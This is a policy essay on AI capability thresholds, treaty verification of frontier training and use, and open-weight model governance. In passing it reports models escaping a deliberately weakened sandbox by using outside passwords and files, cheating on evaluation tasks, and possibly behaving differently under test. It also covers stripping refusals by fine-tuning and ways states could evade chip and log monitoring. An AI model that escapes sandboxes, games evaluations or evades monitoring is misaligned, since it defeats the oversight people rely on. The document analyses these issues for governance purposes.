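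Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached CB-2. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which people worked with the model for up to 16 hours on demanding technical problems, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Anthropic's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that 13 of 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of 16 on the rare earths problem thought they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

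The time saved nearly doubled, while feasibility stayed low. The pass mark determines which result matters more for CB-2, and thezvi complains that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He agrees with the decision but objects that the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides by intuition, so a dangerous model might look like just another modest improvement. One could reply that nobody can directly test a model's ability to help create a novel weapon, and that a precise pass mark on a poor substitute would only look more scientific.

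### Scores and real danger

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability with a simulated company network. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, from exploring the network to taking it over. This is closer to a real attack than a set of separate puzzles, because failing one step prevents the model from reaching the next. AISI found that with a fixed amount of computing, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. That spring, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

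The network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. It is also unclear whether three successes in ten attempts should meet a capability threshold. That rate would be good enough for a criminal who can attack a thousand companies, but poor for a spy who has one target and must not alert it.

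In biology, the gap between test scores and real danger may be wider. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. All attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in producing a virus. Models at the time already did very well on written biology tests, but 5.2% of participants with AI access completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

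The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people in either group succeeded that one or two more successes would have reversed which group did better, and the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from modestly less likely to more than twice as likely. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

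Trials like this may still be what a treaty needs. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), describes Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. He therefore recommends starting with a result that would convince any policymaker, such as a trial in which novices succeed, and working backwards to design the tests. But a laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, and by then developers have usually released stronger models.

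### How the method changes the result

The first half of Righetti's rule, that a model which fails is probably safe, assumes that the test brought out the model's full capability. OpenAI tries to ensure this by testing a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings, with the best software tools available at the time. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may find a better technique later. In AISI's network exercise, a tenfold increase in the computing budget raised performance by up to 59% and required no skill from the person running the test.

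An even larger difference appeared when the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, but a regulator who wants to know what the model could do when skilled people use it would look at the higher one. If the pass mark were 80%, the choice of harness would determine whether the model passed.

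A model's measured capability also depends on how evaluators score its attempts. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It obtained three different values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure because the model did not do the work, count it as a success because the model reached the goal, or exclude it. If the concern is that a model could break into systems, the ability to cheat may be relevant, and counting cheating as failure could make the model look safer than it is.

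Some tests measure a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 had become less inclined to escape, but Anthropic calls it its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, and it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws. A capability threshold based on the sandbox results would therefore have classed the stronger model as the weaker one. Models may also behave differently during testing than in ordinary use.

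### Computing power as a stand-in

Because abilities are hard to measure, lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. A common estimate for a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations.

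That is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on its provider. American rules have used 10^26. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models above that figure, and California used it in SB 1047 and in the frontier-model law it passed in 2025.

Models trained with more computing power have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, when there is no model to test, and outsiders may be able to monitor the chips used. Scholefield and colleagues describe compute thresholds as an "initial filter", an easy way to decide which models should be tested properly. Alternatives such as the quality of the training data or the design of the algorithm have no standard measure.

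Treaty proposals usually set lower thresholds than the laws do, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states regulate models trained with more than 10^21 operations and prohibit those above 10^24, a tenth of the amount at which the EU's extra duties begin. The disagreement is partly about how much risk to accept, but it also suggests that no particular number of operations corresponds to a particular danger.

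The relationship between computing and ability also changes over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in two years and then fall below the EU threshold, with the same abilities. Fine-tuning a model, or letting the finished model compute for longer, also changes the relationship. Experts disagree about whether a threshold should count these later stages, and the finished model's computing happens only after the developer reports its total.

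Companies end up with two frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet the compute thresholds in laws such as the AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* predicts that policymakers who lack a better definition will choose whatever is easiest to measure, probably compute, and that company lawyers will then advise on how to stay just within the rule.

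### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). This measure falls between computing power and tests of particular abilities. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the tokens that came next.

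One proposal is that developers agree not to go beyond a certain perplexity, in combination with other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Unlike computing power, perplexity reflects gains from more efficient training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who called it much better than compute alone for that reason.

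Pachocki listed several weaknesses himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different data to test prediction, so their scores are hard to compare, and a lower perplexity does not correspond to any ability that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a small improvement may bring a large gain in intelligence. The most serious weakness for a threshold is that writing out reasoning before an answer makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. OpenAI's own figures, as thezvi reads them, show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 can clearly do much more.

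According to Reuters, cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the chief scientist's proposal did not specify which milestone would lift the limit, how to measure it, or who would verify it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the first milestone should concern how well people can monitor a model, but concedes that interpreting shared standards would always require some judgement.

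### What a treaty would need in addition

A company can leave much to judgement when it applies its own capability threshold, because it mainly has to convince itself. Governments that distrust one another would need an agreed test, a tester they all accept, a procedure for changing the threshold, and a rule for disputed results.

Agreeing on a test is difficult partly because of secrecy. If the questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, as OpenAI feared had happened with its first set of software flaws. If the questions stay secret, a government whose company fails has to trust whoever wrote them. Some questions, such as those about nuclear weapons, cannot be shared at all. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, and no nuclear power will give its weapons secrets to an international panel to grade an AI model's answers.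 The treaty would also have to fix the harness, the computing budget and the scoring rules, since each can determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

Developers already use outside testers. AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation that would make tests by government agencies or licensed organisations compulsory and let regulators block a release, or even internal training. That could work within one country, but across borders the tester would be handling another state's most valuable software and learning which attacks it can carry out. China is unlikely to accept a British institute in that role, or the United States a Chinese one. An international body might be acceptable to both, but it would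 have to compete with the companies for qualified staff.

Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. Under Miotti's proposal, the parties would review the thresholds at least once a year, and a future agency could adjust them. By comparison, the first change to the chemical weapons schedules took almost 20 months to take effect, and chemicals, unlike AI systems, do not improve in the meantime. A technical agency with the power to change the thresholds would be much quicker, but governments seldom give such an agency power over an industry they consider vital.

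Companies and their critics already dispute results. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for speeding up AI research. thezvi objects that, according to an estimate METR had just made, AI was making such research at the company about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. The estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers it reasonably similar. Nobody has the authority to settle the question. Miotti's draft leaves disagreements between states to negotiation or other peaceful means, which is normal for a treaty but slow when a developer is waiting to release a model.

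The outcome would then depend on how the model is treated during the dispute. If it counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its developer gains from every month of argument. Some proposals would instead require the developer to show that the model is safe, but no evaluation can do that at present. Scholefield and colleagues report that AISI itself has said its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. Strictly applied, this burden of proof would turn the threshold into a ban. A workable compromise might be a time-limited hold, during which a second laboratory repeats the test under the agreed conditions.

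### Rough thresholds with a margin

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this and reply that a threshold does not have to be exact to be useful. Speed limits don't mark the exact point at which driving becomes dangerous either. If tests tend to understate what a model can do, regulators can set the threshold lower, and if computing power is only a loose guide, they can use a low compute threshold to choose models for closer testing. Missing a dangerous model is also worse than flagging a harmless one, because a missed model could kill people, while a false alarm takes up some of the developer's time and money.

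OpenAI acted on this principle in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security without waiting for proof, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, it confirmed the level. A rule that required proof first would have left Astra under weaker controls for most of that time.

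A margin does more harm when crossing the threshold has more severe consequences. If crossing it leads to further tests and better security, a generous margin does little harm, and the hospital's engineer may never notice it. If crossing it leads to a ban, the same margin takes away her repair tool, and governments will press for a higher threshold. A margin also shrinks as training becomes more efficient, so a low number written into a treaty one year may be about right the next and too high the year after. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for thresholds that lead to closer scrutiny and that someone has the power to revise.

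## Verifying limits on use and limits on development

A threshold that triggers closer scrutiny helps only if someone can carry it out. Within one country, a regulator can demand documents and send staff into a laboratory. Rival governments have to persuade each other that they are complying, and each has to decide how much of its own work to reveal. For now, a limit on development looks much easier to verify than a limit on use, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre and misusing one may take only a computer. This advantage comes mostly from the difference in scale, which can change.

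### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) traces much of the success and failure of arms control to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military form from its civilian one. It depends on what each form looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed, and how quickly one could be converted into the other. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology.

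Inspectors have to look closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, a close look exposes weapons and trade secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", because any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal more than the host would accept.

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify as missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads, while missiles sat in underground silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Peaceful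 spacecraft, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons once they could dock with a satellite, because they could then either repair or wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Civilian chemical plants are hard to distinguish from weapons plants, but armies use chemical weapons for only a few tasks, so an inspector at an ink factory learns little about the host country's other military forces. Although the civilian industry is widespread and companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets, governments accepted an intrusive inspection regime.

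Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify. Vaynman and Volpe put drones since 2006 in the dead zone, because military and commercial models look alike and both armies and businesses use them widely. Vaynman and Volpe's scale compares military items with civilian ones, whereas a rule on autonomy has to distinguish between two armed drones that differ only by a software update. An inspector would need the source code, which might also show how the drone recognises targets and so how to fool it. Turkey insisted during the UN talks that nobody should have to share such code.

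Frontier models probably fall at the far end of both scales. The same model can do a company's accounting and break into its servers, and hospitals, banks and armies may all run it. Vaynman and Volpe expect these properties to cause limits on military AI to fail. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, but admit that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

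Their forecast deserves some caution. They graded 24 technologies themselves, knowing how the talks on each had ended, and only five cases fell into the dead zone. They also left out technologies that merely enable weapons, such as electricity or microprocessors. AI arguably belongs in this group, so the forecast applies the theory to a kind of technology it wasn't tested on. The forecast also treats AI as a single technology, even though the building full of chips used to train a model is harder to hide than the trained model, which is a file.

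### Training compared with use

A rough calculation shows how different the traces are. It needs a few assumptions:

- A chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a round figure in line with the leading chips of 2023.
- Training takes the usual six operations per weight for each token, and running a finished model takes two.
- The model has 50 billion active weights, meaning the ones it uses for any one token.
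- A million English words come to about 1.3 million tokens.

At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the figure in American rules. To finish in ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the developer needs roughly 32,000 chips. The finished model uses 2 × 50 billion, or 10^11, operations for each token it writes. A million words take about 1.3 × 10^17 operations, which one chip completes in about five and a half minutes.

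| Activity | Operations | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 10^26 | 32,000 chips for 90 days |
| Fine-tuning the 50-billion-weight model on a billion tokens | 3 × 10^20 | 8 chips for 26 hours |
| Writing a million words with it | 1.3 × 10^17 | 1 chip for 5.5 minutes |

The last figure is optimistic. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, and at a tenth of the assumed speed the million words would take nearly an hour. A model with many inactive weights might also need several chips to fit in memory. But the training run takes about 750 million times as many operations as generating the text, so even a hundredfold correction would leave a gap of about 7.5 million times.

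The training run also leaves traces outside the computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, uses a price of $30,000 for a leading chip, which puts the 32,000 chips at almost $1 billion. Somebody has to build and power the data centre and employ the staff. The paper counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital needs far less than a million words of attack software and may be able to work alone.

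### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that training and use happened as declared, that they complied with the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. A treaty is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst.

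Hidden chips are the most familiar of these problems, because inspectors have long searched for hidden material in other fields. Under a registration scheme, manufacturers would record each AI chip and its first owner, and owners would report every sale or move until the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would ask to see a random sample of the registered chips. Satellite images, including infrared ones that show heat, could help them find undeclared sites.

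Suppose the register lists four million chips, which is about how many the American company Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, according to one estimate. A government secretly diverts 32,000 of them, or 0.8%, for the training run above. If inspectors ask to see 500 chips chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.992^500, or about 98%. If the government diverts only the eight chips needed for fine-tuning, the same 500 checks have a 0.1% chance of revealing the diversion. Both figures assume that the owner cannot pass off a fake as the missing chip, which is why the proposals call for identification marks that are hard to copy.

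Much of this is ready or nearly ready. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses tamper-evident cameras and checks new buildings for hidden rooms. Tracing chips sold before the register existed would be harder. The scheme reveals the location and size of data centres, which an enemy could use to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

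Registration also depends on which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking and inspecting AI hardware, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement. It also considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. These objections may be the larger obstacle, since even good inspection methods are useless if a government refuses to let inspectors into a data centre.

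### Checking a declared training run

A registered chip may still be used to train a forbidden model. The chips used to train models are also used to run them for customers, often in the same building. A data centre's power consumption may show whether it is training models or running them, but not which model it is training or what data it uses.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit set out a way to check whether a declared training run is what really took place, which Baker and colleagues develop further. In outline, it works like this:

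1. The developer declares its code, data and final weights, and keeps copies of the weights from many points during training.
2. Inspectors choose random stretches of the run, each lying between two copies.
3. On chips that both sides trust, they start from the earlier copy, repeat that stretch with the declared code and data, and see whether they arrive at approximately the later copy.
4. They use power meters to estimate how much computing the chips did in total, and compare this with the declared work.

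Repeating 1% of the run in the example would occupy about 320 trusted chips for 90 days, which is affordable. But a dishonest developer might construct a false history that passes the third step, and researchers have not yet found tests that would catch every such history. Even if the fourth step's estimate of total computing were accurate to within 1%, the developer could still hide 10^24 operations. That is a small fraction of a frontier training run, but it is enough for the example model to write about 7.5 trillion words.

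The developer also has to let inspectors work with its weights, code and data, which are its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a jointly guarded computing cluster. The inspectors would supply the chips and make sure nobody tampered with them. The developer would bring in the model, control every cable out of the building and search people as they left. Inspectors could take out little more than a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant".

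### Six layers

Individual checks can be imperfect if a cheat must defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, and argue that a full version of each could perform all four tasks by itself. The first layer uses features inside the AI chips. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can keep a signed record of the chip's work. "Confidential computing" lets inspectors run an agreed test on an encrypted model and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a small pilot with Anthropic and the group OpenMined.

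Such features offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they are probably not secure enough to convince a rival state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certificate. Governments would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, which would be hard for China if the chips are American. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

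Two other layers avoid this by attaching separate devices to existing chips. One measures power, heat and similar signals, as in the check on total computing. The other, a network tap, records the data that chips send one another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops this into a method for recording a cluster's traffic as raw evidence of what it computed. The method does not address undeclared chips. Taps also work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner hands over the key, and either condition makes theft easier.

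The remaining three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. There is some historical support for them. Hatz recounts how Soviet spying undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. One scholar she reviews concluded that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even from a project guarded like Los Alamos. A government could reduce the risk of leaks by using a small, carefully vetted team, and AI that automates research may make small teams more common.

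| Method | Main cost | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and site inspections | Tracing chips already sold | Mostly existing methods | Location and size of data centres |
| Security features in chips | Up to $120 billion to replace four million chips | Early versions, probably breakable | Chip designs, and the model if security fails |
| Network taps | Perhaps one device for every chip | The strongest need redesigned hardware | Data passing between chips |
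| Power sensors and repeated training | Sensors and a trusted cluster | Technical problems unsolved | Weights, code and training data |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Low | Could start soon | Whatever staff know |
| National intelligence | Governments already pay for it | In use | Whatever the agencies find |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on these layers, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done. Their paper had not gone through formal peer review, and nobody has tested most of the devices against a determined government. Funding was small when they wrote, with research on one leading type of monitoring device receiving $4.1 million in 2024, less than the price of 140 chips.

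Better technology may also not be enough, because each side of a treaty has to trust it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may come to distrust chip monitoring just because they think somebody could subvert it. As a last resort, they could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is disconnected. That check is convincing and exposes hardly any secrets, but a limit meant only for training would then also stop customers, such as hospitals, from using the models on those chips.

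### Checking how people use a model

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can record every request and every answer. A treaty could require each state to make its providers keep such logs, search them for forbidden uses and show inspectors the results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes running classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, over every customer request, tool use and model output to detect forbidden AI research. A treaty on cyberattacks could use the same method.

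Trusted hardware could help show that the logs are complete. The chips would sign a certificate for each answer, stating which model produced it and from what input, so that a provider could not omit answers from the logs unnoticed. A developer could also encrypt its weights so that only monitored chips can read them. Baker and colleagues think that network taps and features built into chips might in this way cover even small-scale use, which would fall within the margin of error of power meters. A limited version of the certificates already exists as open-source software, but it can be no more secure than the chip that signs them.

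Storing logs takes far less work than reviewing them. If a provider answers a billion harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, someone has to review 100,000 false alarms a day. Some will be hard to resolve because a hospital's engineer and a criminal may ask the model to find the same software flaw in the same words. The criminal reveals his purpose only if he also asks for a ransom note, which he can write without the model.

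The secrets at risk belong mostly to people who have nothing to do with the treaty. The log of the engineer's session lists unrepaired security holes in her hospital's software, and she would not want a foreign inspector to read it. Other customers' logs contain medical records, legal advice and unpublished research. A sealed automatic check could be designed to report only whether it had found a violation, but people would have to read at least some of the text before accusing anyone.

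Instead of reading the logs, inspectors could open ordinary accounts and test whether the public product refuses forbidden requests. This costs little and reveals almost no confidential information, but Baker and colleagues point out that it would miss uses that are not public, such as a government's own hacking operation. A dishonest provider might also recognise the inspectors and give them a more restrictive model. Providers also have no logs of what people do with downloaded weights.

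### Is development really the easier half?

The claim that governments can verify development depends on those 32,000 chips. Barnett and Scher think countries can probably see much of one another's frontier projects now, because training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

Limits on development become harder to verify as training a given model takes fewer chips. If better algorithms halved the computing needed every year, and chips doubled in speed every two years, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. These rates are illustrative, but the number of chips needed is clearly falling. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of chips running for months, so at these rates their scheme would stop covering the model within four years. They accept that verification cannot hold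 back any particular ability forever. Its purpose, in their view, is to watch the most advanced models so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the abilities spread.

Developers are also learning to train one model across many sites. A hundred buildings with 320 chips each attract less attention than one with 32,000, and satellites may miss them. A chip register could still work, because the chips have to be bought, and whistleblowers could still expose violations, because more sites usually mean more staff. Methods based on AI chips would fail altogether if a violator could train on thousands of home computers, though it might be hard to keep that many accomplices quiet.

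Post-training is the most serious gap in verification today. Anyone who has the weights of the example model can fine-tune it for attacks in about a day on eight chips, and the sampling scheme had almost no chance of detecting a run that small. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model's better attempts at a task, can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The model spends much of the training producing attempts, so the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers.

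*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes how a violator could do forbidden research in a small secret data centre, then train the resulting model openly on a large monitored cluster. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine declared training runs for unfamiliar methods and improper data. These inspections would also expose honest developers' new methods, which may be the secrets that keep them ahead of their rivals.

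Limits on use can sometimes be verified, because some forbidden uses are very large. If a government used the example model to read ten billion private messages a day, at 30 tokens each, it would keep about 870 chips busy day and night. A model a tenth of the size might be good enough, and would need only about 87 chips. Either programme would also need engineers, analysts and a supply of intercepted messages, which whistleblowers could reveal or foreign spies could discover.

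Enforcement of rules on use has traditionally relied on forensic evidence. METR and Redwood Research could reconstruct much of the intrusion into Hugging Face, but they had the cooperation of the company responsible, which had been slow to recognise that the agents were its own. A government that had ordered such an attack would be unlikely to cooperate. Vaynman and Volpe's advice to watch behaviour therefore suits a rule that forbids the break-in better than a rule that forbids using AI for it, because the victim can often prove that a break-in happened but can seldom prove that AI was used.

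Whether inspectors can detect an activity depends more on its scale than on whether it is development or use. Governments may be able to verify limits on very large training runs fairly soon, and on very large deployments if they accept more intrusive inspections. They have little prospect of verifying each other's small activities, whether fine-tuning a model or asking it to devise an attack. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a frontier model may be dangerous even if people use it only on a small scale.

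This gap is serious but familiar where private criminals are concerned. Each state can search its own providers' logs, seize computers and question suspects without needing a rival's inspectors. A state's own conduct is harder to check. If the military unit runs a copy of the flaw-finding model on a few chips on its own premises, no provider keeps a log, the chip register will probably not show it, and the staff are sworn to secrecy. Other governments would have to rely on spies and on evidence left after an attack, as they already do when people break into computers without AI.

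## Open-weight models and use restrictions across borders

A provider's logs and filters work only while people must use the model through the provider. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, including people in countries that never agreed to the rules the developer follows. Limits on use then depend on the model's licence and the law where the user is.

### What publication gives up

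If the developer of the flaw-finding model keeps it on its own servers, the developer can refuse a request for a working attack and record who made it. If the same customer keeps rephrasing the request, the developer can suspend the account and tell the police. If outsiders find a way around the filters, the developer can repair them for every customer at once or withdraw the model. Criminals can still open accounts under false names, but the developer can usually correct a mistake.

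A developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities. The developer can release a safer version later, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. Before publication, it can train the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo those refusals easily with further training. When AISI tested recent open-weight models, their safeguards barely hindered the testing.

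The law of the user's state may not add much. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law. None of those jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. Nearly every country has laws against breaking into computers, but they usually apply only after a break-in has happened.

### Licences and the Llama case

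The licence under which people may copy and run a model's weights can forbid certain uses, as a company's usage policy does for a hosted service. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that the terms vary widely even among models described as open. Several of the strongest models have no such limits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classes GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, all from Chinese companies, as "unrestricted", but lists restrictions on use for Google's Gemma 4 and an earlier Kimi model.

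Meta's Llama models came with restrictions, including a ban on military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It could do little more, because it could not switch the model off and a Chinese court was unlikely to order a military academy to obey an American licence. A few days later Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

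ChatBIT probably had little military value, because the researchers had started from a small model and added only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Although the case is good evidence that a licence cannot stop a foreign army from using a model, it does little to show that Llama made that army much stronger.

### One attack through four countries

A company in state A publishes the model that finds software flaws, after training it to refuse requests for help with attacks. A programmer in state B removes the refusals and posts the altered copy online. A criminal in state C downloads it, finds a flaw in the software of a hospital in state D, locks the patient records and demands a ransom.

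D can claim jurisdiction over the criminal because the damage occurred there, and C can claim it because he acted there. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its parties to establish jurisdiction over offences committed in their territory. According to its explanatory report, this includes an attack from abroad on a computer in the territory. But D's police cannot arrest the criminal in C, and they need C's help to seize his computer. If he had used a hosted model, they could have asked the company in A for his account records. With a downloaded copy, the only record of what he asked the model may be on his computer.

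Extradition works reasonably well between parties to the convention. They must treat hacking as an extraditable offence if it carries a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison in both states. A state that refuses to extradite one of its own citizens must, if asked, submit the case to its own prosecutors. Russia and China are not parties, and neither extradites its own citizens. If C is such a country, D may have to wait until the criminal travels abroad, which is how the police have caught several hackers.

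The programmer in B has a better defence. The convention's article on hacking tools covers him only if he adapted the model mainly for crime and meant somebody to use it for crime. Novelists and security researchers also want models that refuse fewer requests. B could probably convict him if he advertised his copy to extortionists, but if he only posted it, D would have trouble showing that he meant to help anyone attack a hospital.

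Contract law gives the hospital almost no remedy because it is not a party to the licence. The company in A could sue the programmer or the criminal for breach only if the licence restricted use. Even then, it has lost little money itself and would need a foreign court to enforce any judgment. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the company may have no claim against someone who obtained the file from a third party and never accepted the terms.

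The hospital might do better to sue the company, which has money and a known address, for its own carelessness. The company would reply that the deliberate acts of two strangers came between its release of the model and the harm.

### Did state A owe D anything?

In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court relied partly on a state's general duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Lawyers call this standard "due diligence" because it requires reasonable efforts rather than success.

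If C's government knew about the criminal and ignored him, it may well have breached this duty. The case against A is much weaker. The attack did not come from A's territory, and when the company published the model, A's government knew at most that somebody might misuse it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, does not require states to take general precautions against attacks that nobody has yet planned. Some governments, including Britain's, doubt that states have a binding duty of due diligence specific to cyberspace, whereas France and the Netherlands think they already do.

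Environmental law has a duty that starts earlier. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state should require prior authorisation for activities on its territory that risk significant harm across a border. The articles probably don't cover a release of weights, even if it carries that risk, because they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Unlike pollution, which does damage by itself after crossing a border, the weights harmed nobody in D until the criminal used them.

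D's best argument would be that A's own officials had tested the model, found that it could break into hospital computer systems without an expert's help, and let the company publish it anyway. Even then, D would probably lose under present law. Accepting this argument would also favor governments that never test models, because they could more easily plead ignorance. A treaty could remove that advantage by requiring each state to have powerful models tested before its companies publish the weights.

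### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag differs by field. In October 2026, the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

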